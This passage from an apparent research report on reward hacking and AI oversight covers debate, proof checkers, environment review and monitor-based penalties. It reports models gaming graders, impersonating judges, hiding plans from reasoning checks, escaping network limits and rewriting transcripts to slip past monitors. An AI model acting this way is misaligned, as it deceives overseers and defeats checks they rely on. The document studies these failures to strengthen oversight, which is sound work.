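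In the bug-fixing runs described earlier, where a monitor looked for shortcuts, the tests became less useful as a grader during training. In the run without the monitor's penalties, the share of attempts that passed the tests stayed high, but the share that passed without a flagged shortcut fell sharply towards the end. Even after the team removed known leaks from its environments, attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

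The team did not test policies of different sizes with the same grader, so its evidence covers what happens within a run, not across generations of models. The broader claim rests more on argument. Part of that argument is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem rules out a perfect grader but not an adequate one, because a grader can reject any program it can't verify.

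### Graders with more tools and computing power

Reading a web page's code doesn't reveal whether its menus open. The Qwen team's first judge for web pages scored them from code and screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items per task. It ranked eight models in much the same order as human raters did, but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. This low agreement matters more than the ranking because training depends on individual scores. Models trained with such judges also learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

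The replacement grader tests the page by using it as a visitor would. One model plans the clicks and keystrokes, software carries them out in a real browser and records the screen, and a judge scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Policies trained with this grader did better on test tasks, and their code length stayed stable.

For whole software projects, the team built a grading agent that turns the specification into a checklist, writes its own tests and runs them. The team gave it up to four versions of each of 104 projects and checked whether it chose the one that did best on the project's original tests. An early form of the agent did so 58% of the time. It often tested single functions when the program as a whole was broken, and it sometimes repaired the code before grading it. New instructions raised the figure to 67%, but a longer list of rules then lowered it to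 60%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of four models tested as the grader, reached 70%.

Even the versions that Opus 4.7 rated as good enough averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests. The conditions were also easy, because the models that wrote the projects had not trained against the agent. When the team used an agent of this kind to select training examples, the resulting model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

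Users notice faults that no grader checks for, so the team also used about 536,000 exchanges between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled 20% of the engineers' reactions negative and only 3.5% positive. The team expected a stronger policy to exploit any reward model built from these labels, so it trained the model directly on the labelled conversations. The model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same data. This method avoids a live grader that the policy can probe, but users can object only to faults they notice.

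### Critiques and debate

A judge might overlook that a program meant to count the primes below n also counts n itself. If a critic points out that the program returns 4 for n = 7 instead of 3, the judge can easily confirm the error. A copy of the policy can serve as the critic, so the critic's skill grows with the policy's.

In *debate*, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge, and any reward one gains, the other loses. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recounts the original theoretical result that a judge with little computing time could supervise every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both sides argue perfectly. But a real debater can make a long argument with a hidden error that an honest opponent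 can't find with reasonable effort. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Early practical results were modest. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain in a judge's accuracy from training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters argued for assigned answers to multiple-choice reading questions.

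*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of these problems itself and was not updated during training. The model wrote a solution, then critiqued it as its own opponent. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

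| Grader during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. Its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, while the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so keeping accuracy stable matters more to them than a gain of two percentage points.

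But the critic also learned to hack the judge. In early trials it wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy with the weakened judge close to that of the ordinary debate with the standard judge.

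In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. Developers would deploy only the solver, so false critiques do no harm as long as the solutions improve. In a similar experiment, reported in *Research update*, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to denounce correct solutions in emotive language. The judge rejected more and more of these correct solutions. They ran each setting only once.

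It is less clear that the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used selection in place of training. It sampled 50 solutions, and 50 critiques of each, for each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. It then simulated a solver and a critic that each submit whichever of several samples the judge scores most in their favour. On the programming questions, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them less accurate, and adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the study, later found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped far more than picking the harshest critique.

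Kenton and colleagues, in contrast, got no benefit in preliminary trials from critics that weren't trained along with the solver. The two findings may be compatible. Selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas training lets a solver develop a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and an untrained critic may be unable to counter it. Whether the critic must be trained too matters in practice because training both sides is slower and less stable. Debate also matters beyond training, since the UK's AI Security Institute has made it part of its work on safety cases, as Pfau (2025) describes in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*.

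### Solutions written for a weak checker

Developers can also train the policy to make its work easier to check. In a *prover–verifier game*, a strong model, the prover, submits solutions to a weak one, the verifier. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. Developers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution, labeled correct or wrong, and start another round. Ideally, the game ends with a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution from any source.

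This has lowered accuracy. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained this way solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss by first training a solver for accuracy alone, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained on both aims at once reached only 22.3%, though this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

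Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers. On problems that nobody can answer, developers would have to trust that the verifier's skill carries over.

Retraining the verifier made it harder to fool, since the sneaky role needed more training in the second round to find convincing errors. Each of these errors gets the right label because the correct answers are known. The Qwen team's updates to its monitor have no such guarantee, because they depend on an AI reviewer that a more capable policy might also deceive.

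### How quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how an overseer's chances of success depend on the difference in capability between it and its opponent. They had language models play both roles in four games. In one game, the opponent hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer has to flag it. In another, the overseer judges a debate. The other two are the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

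The researchers rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The researchers then fitted a curve relating skill at each game to general capability. The curve is flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more capability brings no advantage.

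An overseer facing an opponent rated 400 points higher in general capability had an estimated 51.7% chance of successful oversight in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% in the escape game. A judge that picks a side at random wins half its debates, so even the debate figure is barely better than chance.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the overseer leads by 300 points in the game when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill for either side. Overseeing an opponent 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 64% of the time each, and both succeed 41% of the time. Four steps of 100 points succeed 76% of the time each, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.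 Adding steps helps only until the extra chances of failure outweigh the better odds at each step.

In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the backdoor game, the opponents improved faster than the overseers, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked rather than ones that were harder to spot. All the opponents were prompted to play their roles, and none had been trained against its overseer. Such training would probably lower the overseer's chances of winning.

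In a later test, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) also found that the overseer needs a minimum level of capability. Debate worked better than having a single model argue its case to the judge, but only when the judge was above that level. In an earlier version of the paper, they traced most of the benefit to the critic's first message and advised developers to make sure that the judge verifies a critique instead of trusting it.

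### Proof checkers

Using a formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to multiplying 83 by 97. The checker applies the same fixed rules whether a student or a superhuman model wrote the proof. Unless the checker has a bug or the computer running it is tampered with, no amount of searching will produce an accepted proof of a false statement, so the capability gap doesn't matter.

The weak point is the statement to be proved. Suppose developers ask for a prime counter with a proof that, for every n, it returns how many whole numbers from 1 to n − 1 have no divisors except 1 and themselves. The number 1 fits this description but isn't prime, so a program that provably meets the description returns 5 for n = 10 instead of 4. Lean's conventions can cause similar mistakes. Subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers belong to a type without negatives, and dividing by zero also gives 0. If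 developers overlook such a convention, their statement may be much easier to prove than the one they intended, and training will then reward proofs that exploit the difference.

Developers can lower this risk by choosing the statement to be proved before the policy sees the task, so that the policy can't substitute an easier one. A person then has to check the few lines of the statement instead of a proof that may run to thousands. This saves less work for software, because a full specification of a large program can be almost as long as the program. Nobody knows how to state formally that a web page is pleasant to use or that a research idea is promising.

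### Should an agent aim at its grader's approval?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner raised an objection that would apply even to excellent graders, when an agent's own goal is to be rated highly. Turner compares two children, one who wants to work hard at school and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child grows cleverer, he finds things that his mother overrates, and eventually ways to get top marks from her without working.

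The more plans such an agent considers, the more its choice depends on the grader's errors. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve. The best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. Real errors can be much larger, because a plan may include steps that mislead the grader. Turner thinks simple goals have the same problem, since a strong enough search would also find the flaws in a grader that scores flower planting. He concludes that developers should not build agents that search for whatever their graders rate highest.

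Turner does not object to using a grader in training to instil a goal, provided that the model ends up pursuing the goal rather than the grader's approval. Whether training achieves this is an empirical question, and the evidence from Højmark and colleagues is discouraging. They found that as o3's capability training went on, its honesty depended increasingly on what it believed the grader rewarded.

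One reply is that a grader only needs to withstand the search that a policy actually carries out. In DeepMind's experiment, a weak judge with a critic withstood a whole training run. But developers would still have to estimate how hard a future model will search. Supporters of debate also hope that the critic will improve as fast as the solver. Turner doubted that improving both together would help, because checking a plan loses its usual advantage when the plan's author knows how the grader works and targets its weaknesses.

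The two camps agree on much of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it, and they propose debate for this purpose. An older result from game-playing AI favours Turner's pessimism. Researchers trained attackers that reliably beat superhuman Go programs, and training the programs against such attacks did not solve the problem. Proof checkers are an exception, but they grade a text by fixed rules, whereas Turner is concerned with plans that a grader must judge by their effects on the world.

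*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that the danger can be reduced without a perfect grader, because a model has more reason to exploit a system that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal. This is another reason not to include monitors' outputs in the reward, though a model that knows about the monitors may still try to evade them.

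### Work with no clear check

Pfau worries most about AI models that take over alignment research, because so much of that work depends on judgement. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model, or of a few similar ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies conclude that a system is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real danger. All five would miss it once in 3,125 cases if their errors were independent, but once in five if they shared one blind spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* casts doubt on whether debate or similar methods can fix this, because they lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

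Pfau also doubts that developers can isolate the judgement and check it separately. A model that programs an experiment decides how to organise the code, what to plot and which results to mention. Even a long task with a clear final test contains dozens of such decisions, more than anyone can practically check. He also expects errors of judgement to become more common. Models now learn judgement partly from human examples, such as the explanations mathematicians write with their proofs. As models move beyond what people can do, such examples will run out, and training will depend more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide.

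*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about part of the problem. Models could first automate experimental safety research, where results are easier to check, and developers could use that research to test and improve oversight methods for work that is harder to check. Developers could also train models on tasks that people can check and rely on good habits carrying over to tasks that people can't. They would then have to predict how the model will generalise, because they could not measure its performance on the work that matters most.

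## How do developers find flawed graders among thousands of training tasks?

A developer can study one grader closely, attack it with fake submissions and rewrite it. But training a frontier model takes thousands of environments from many teams and companies, and new ones keep arriving, so developers first have to find the graders that need repair.

### Where the environments come from

Developers build some environments themselves, buy others from specialist start-ups and data-labelling companies, or work with the makers of the software that the model is learning to use. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simulated copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training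 then uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, so a cheap, faulty task can waste more money than it saved.

The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes many rounds of revision to achieve. They also described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more environments. Experts who can write tasks are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they don't leave the writing to a language model. One researcher complained that many suppliers have an AI quickly build a buggy copy of a website that is useless for training.

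Buyers also check how hard a task is. Several interviewees wanted a model to solve it in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, since a task that no model ever solves may be impossible. But an impossible task can still pass this check if a model hacks the grader, because the hack counts as the required success. To catch this, a person has to read the successful attempt or solve the task without seeing the answer.

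In *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes typical faults in training environments from a buyer's perspective. In one example, a simulated sales database returns records that are several minutes old. The agent makes sensible decisions from these records but gets a low score, so it learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer-service environment gives a reward when a support ticket changes to "resolved", so the agent learns to click the button without fixing the problem. An environment may also fail to reset fully, so that one episode affects the score of the next. As a rule of thumb, if more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, developers should repair it before they blame the model. Auriel W also wants environments to stop with an error when something breaks,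 because losing an episode does less harm than learning from a misleading one.

@SkyeSharkie gave a harsher account in a post about working for an outside supplier of training data before being laid off. According to the post, the supplier rushed nearly all its environments. Staff could mark one as faulty, but managers strongly discouraged this because it reduced output. Staff built tasks around the parts that worked, and the company encouraged staff and models to work around the faults to get a passing score. @SkyeSharkie doesn't name the employer, so outsiders can't verify the post. The account fits what Barber and Denain heard about the difficulty of checking work at scale, but one person's experience can't show how common such practices are. None of these accounts includes a defect rate for purchased environments or compares them with those that developers build themselves.

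### Review before and during a run

Before training, Anthropic uses an automated process to check its training environments for possible reward hacks and for prompts that ask for one thing while the grader rewards another. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that this process had found many faults. It had not measured how many the process missed, but it knew that the model had trained on some faulty environments. A separate check looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power or resources, and none scored highly.

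Developers also review the training episodes themselves. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. Tools based on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read the summaries and related transcripts. They found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, sometimes downloading data that let it skip the work. In about 0.2% of episodes, it gained more access inside its environment than the developers had intended.

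Such rates are too low for people to find cases by reading transcripts at random. At 0.01%, a reader would need to read about 6,900 transcripts for an even chance of seeing at least one successful case. Yet a run of 800,000 episodes would contain about 80 such cases, and each could earn a reward.

Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue in a real run. It was unreliable when the model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, looked for tasks that offered easy points, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI judge accepted it. In all these cases, the model's individual actions can look like ordinary work. The last case also suggests that a monitor built on a language model can share the weaknesses of a grader built on one.

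Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them look more innocent. When the model had one attempt per hack, the monitor still rated every one as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, so they don't get this feedback.

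Reviewers often rely on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and a fault in the training environments can make that evidence unreliable too. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error let the code that computed the reward read this reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If a grader can penalise a model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave its plans out of it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers might then miss some gaming or mistake deliberate misconduct for an accident. However, Redwood does not consider these incidents representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work.

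Even honest-looking reasoning can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In another of the incidents, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitor flagged nothing. Reviewing each episode both with and without the reasoning would have caught more than doing only one.

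### Repair and rollback

When monitoring exposes a hack, Anthropic's stated policy is to find and fix the cause, such as an incorrect reward or a hole in the sandbox. But fixing the environment doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it, so in February 2026 Anthropic also rolled back the three days of training in which Mythos Preview had learned to write notes to an imaginary reviewer. The later someone notices a problem, the more training a rollback discards. Developers also need to identify a checkpoint without the habit, which is harder if the habit grows slowly from a level too low to detect.

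### The April freeze

Anthropic began building its review tools after Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it had not noticed that model's tendency to hack until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during each run. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one the system flagged. Staff could not filter or fix hacks and configuration errors as fast as they appeared.

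In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. One team rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification, with safeguards against exposing the model's reasoning to the grader. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

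During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, so the share open to hacking may have been smaller. But the figure excludes any flaws the review missed. It also counts environments rather than episodes, and a faulty environment that a run uses often can do more harm than several it rarely uses.

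Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### What dismissed flags cost

These dismissals can matter a lot. Suppose a developer has 10,000 environments, 1,000 of them flawed. An automated review catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

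| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |

People now have to examine 1,350 environments. At two hours each, this takes 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for one person. A third of the flags are false, so reviewers get used to dismissing flags. If they also dismiss a fifth of the true ones, 180 flawed environments go back into training along with the 100 that the review didn't flag. That makes 280, nearly three times the 100 expected from a 90% catch rate.

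In this example, improving the reviewers' decisions helps more than improving the detector. Raising the detector's catch rate from 90% to 95% would lower the number of flawed environments in training from 280 to 240. Halving the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss would lower it from 280 to 190.

Reviewing also gets harder as flawed environments become rarer. If the next batch of 10,000 contains only 280 flawed environments, the same review will flag 252 of them, along with 486 sound ones. About two in three flags will then be false, which gives a reviewer under time pressure more reason to assume the next one is false too.

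OpenAI similarly detected a problem before the Hugging Face incident but failed to respond to it properly. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent in late May using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase it, but testing resumed and agents had rebuilt it by July 8.

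OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure about a severe alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. But the 30-minute rule applies to the most severe alerts, and a program that passes its tests with a table of stored primes is unlikely to trigger one, so catching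 ordinary grader flaws still depends on slower review.

OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but this gives little idea of how many it has missed. It found some of the rewarded exploits from its May and June runs only after the incident, when it searched millions of episodes with monitors it had improved using hindsight. OpenAI also says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task in a large run is solvable as intended. A check before training can't rule out infrastructure problems, because a service that worked during the check may fail during the run and make a sound task impossible.

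Models can help find flawed graders. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If a model reports a way to hack a grader, developers can try it to confirm that it works.

### Is repairing environments enough?

Anthropic's account prompted a debate about how much misbehaviour developers can prevent by fixing their training environments. The argument for fixing them relies on evidence that flawed environments cause much of the misbehaviour. For example, a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. The production models had probably been trained on some flawed environments too, so reducing the number seems to help even if some remain.

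Newer models also behave better. Anthropic gave its models simulated jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason for the differences and believes that removing exploitable environments helped. However, it had also expanded the training that teaches models to respect boundaries, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from removing those environments.

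Critics object that some flaws will always remain. A developer might reduce the share of flawed environments from 10% to 1%, but is unlikely to reach zero while it keeps adding new environments. An environment that is sound for one model can also be flawed for a more capable one. The OpenAI agent that copied a hidden software library used a previously unknown vulnerability, and the same environment would have been safe for a model unable to find it. Developers may therefore have to recheck every environment, even unchanged ones, for each new model. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

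Defenders of repair reply that cheating only has to earn less on average than honest work. Suppose the 280 flawed environments from the example stay in training, a hack always works in them and never works elsewhere, and the model can't tell which they are. Trying a hack then earns an average reward of 0.028. Honest work earns 0.30 on tasks that the model can solve 30% of the time, so training favours honesty on those tasks. On tasks that it can solve only 1% of the time, hacking still earns more. But if every failed hack also incurs a penalty of 0.1, the average reward for hacking falls to about −0.07, which is worse than trying honestly and failing.

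This argument fails if the model can recognise where hacks work. Suppose 200 of the 280 flawed environments belong to a group of 400 similar spreadsheet tasks. Within that group, a hack succeeds half the time and earns 0.45 on average even with the penalty, which beats an honest pass rate of 30%. The model can learn to cheat on spreadsheets and work honestly everywhere else. Cheating therefore has to earn less than honest work within every group of tasks the model can tell apart, and a more capable model can tell more groups apart. The penalty also gives the model a reason to hide its hacks.

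Real flaws cluster in particular kinds of tasks. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating websites and applications, and some of these tasks could no longer be solved as intended. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other users' accounts and made up data. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of these tasks.

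The behaviour nevertheless became less common during Mythos 5's training, which suggests that it did not increase reward on average, even in the flawed tasks. In OpenAI's run, by contrast, agents increasingly probed their infrastructure, and some earned rewards for it. A count of flawed environments would not have predicted this difference. Developers also need to track whether each kind of cheating becomes more common within each group of tasks.

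Even if training never rewards cheating, a model may learn only that cheating goes unrewarded in training. Anthropic therefore treats repairing flawed graders as one measure among several. It had early versions of environments that set impossible tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure, but left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

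## How can training limit the damage from gaming that gets through?

Some flawed graders remain in a training run even after careful review, and the developers don't know which ones. But they can choose a training method that slows the spread of a hack or limits what the model learns from it.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

The simplest remedy is to train less. In the earlier two-strategy example, a hack that starts at 0.1% of attempts reaches 50% at a total pressure of 10.6. If developers stop at half that pressure, the hack reaches only about 3%. However, stopping early also limits honest learning, and developers need a reference score or another outside measure to know when to stop.

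Developers can instead use the KL penalty described earlier, a form of *drift penalty*. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike early stopping, this sets a limit that holds however long training runs. The exponential in the earlier formula for the best policy is exp(reward/β), so in the two-strategy example a β of 0.2 holds the hack at 2.5% of attempts, while a β of 0.1 lets it reach 40%. The penalty holds back honest discoveries too. A sound new method that starts at 0.1% of attempts and passes as often as the hack would also stay at 2.5%.

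Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured both the benefit and the drawback. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of grader: a program that checked the answer and its format, and a weak AI judge with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved.

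| Training method | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the weak judge and no penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it started. Models fooled the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The drift penalty kept the larger model from collapsing but barely helped the smaller one. When a program did the grading, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. This loss explains why some developers, including the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, have dropped the penalty for tasks that a program can grade. Others keep it because it makes training more stable.

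*Gradient regularisation*, in the last row, penalises the size of the training gradient instead of the distance from the starting model. A large gradient means that a small change to the policy would change the reward a lot, as when a high score depends on one particular arrangement of brackets. The penalty steers training towards policies with less fragile scores. It did best in all four columns, although the results for the larger model appear to come from single runs. The gradient also grew as hacking began, so developers who lack correct answers could use it as a warning. But some hacks aren't fragile. If a judge overrates every long answer, the method might favour long answers, and the gradient would give no warning. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it in their experiments.

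An agent can also prepare a hack over many steps, for example by weakening a test early on and benefiting from it much later. *MONA*, a method from 2025, trains the agent to look only a short way ahead. It rewards each action according to an overseer's judgement of whether that action will be useful later, not according to the eventual result. The agent then gains nothing from a preparatory step unless the overseer approves of it. In tests, the method prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even though the overseer could not detect them. However, the agent probably won't learn good long-term plans if the overseer can't see the value of their early steps, and the method offers no protection against single-step hacks.

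### Penalising flagged episodes or discarding them

A monitor lets developers act on particular episodes. Suppose two of eight prime-counting programs pass. One is honest, the other is just the five-row table, and a monitor flags the table. Without the monitor, both programs would have an advantage of 1.73. If the developers take away the table's reward, its advantage falls to −0.38 and the honest program's rises to 2.65, so training makes the table less likely. If they discard the table's episode, the honest program has an advantage of 2.45 among the remaining seven, and the table has no direct effect on the update.

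A benchmark published in December 2025 compared these two approaches. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems graded by a function called run_tests. If the model's code defined its own run_tests, that function replaced the real tests. The model tried this in 0.09% of attempts before training, but it learned the hack within about 100 steps. After training without a safeguard, it hacked 79% of test problems.

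With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking near zero and discarding kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw. The researchers then tried four less accurate monitors: two versions of the perfect one, with 10% and 30% of their verdicts reversed, a probe that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

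Penalties usually worked even with poor monitors. The probe was right about 80% of the time, and penalties based on it kept hacking at zero. The AI judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85–95% of the hacks, and penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. When the developers discarded flagged episodes instead, the model learned to hack in one of the three runs with the probe and two of the three with the judge. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties.

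The one failure with penalties happened with the monitor that was right 90% of the time, while the less accurate probe had none. The size of the penalty helps to explain this. A correct program earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for its format, and a flagged hack lost 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.80$$

Most honest failures received a reward of only 0.5, so hacking still received more reward on problems the model couldn't solve. Ignoring false alarms, a penalty of more than about 3.3 points would have removed this advantage.

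Discarding episodes failed because, when a monitor throws out more than half of them, the few hacks it misses make up a larger share of the rest and have more influence on the update. Even the perfect monitor kept correct programs that also replaced the tests, so training still reinforced part of the hack.

Inaccurate monitors also flagged honest work, which made the models worse at programming. With equally accurate monitors, penalties did slightly more harm than discarding, leaving programming scores about 2.3 points lower. Penalties therefore seem better against hacks that the monitor usually catches, while discarding does less harm when the monitor flags good work by mistake.

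If a monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, a model can learn to use that kind. Reversing verdicts at random doesn't imitate this weakness. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues among the evidence that rewarding a model when a monitor finds no misconduct can teach it to conceal its misconduct.

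### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward

A grader that penalises written plans to hack can teach a model to hack without writing its plans down, so developers try to show graders only the model's actions and final answer. But keeping the model's reasoning hidden from every grader in a large training run has proved difficult.

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its AI graders had seen the reasoning of models in training. It found the error with a new system that searches past runs for such cases. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. OpenAI found no clear difference between the scores this grader gave with and without the reasoning. A general measure of how well the reasoning reveals the model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant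 during the affected training.

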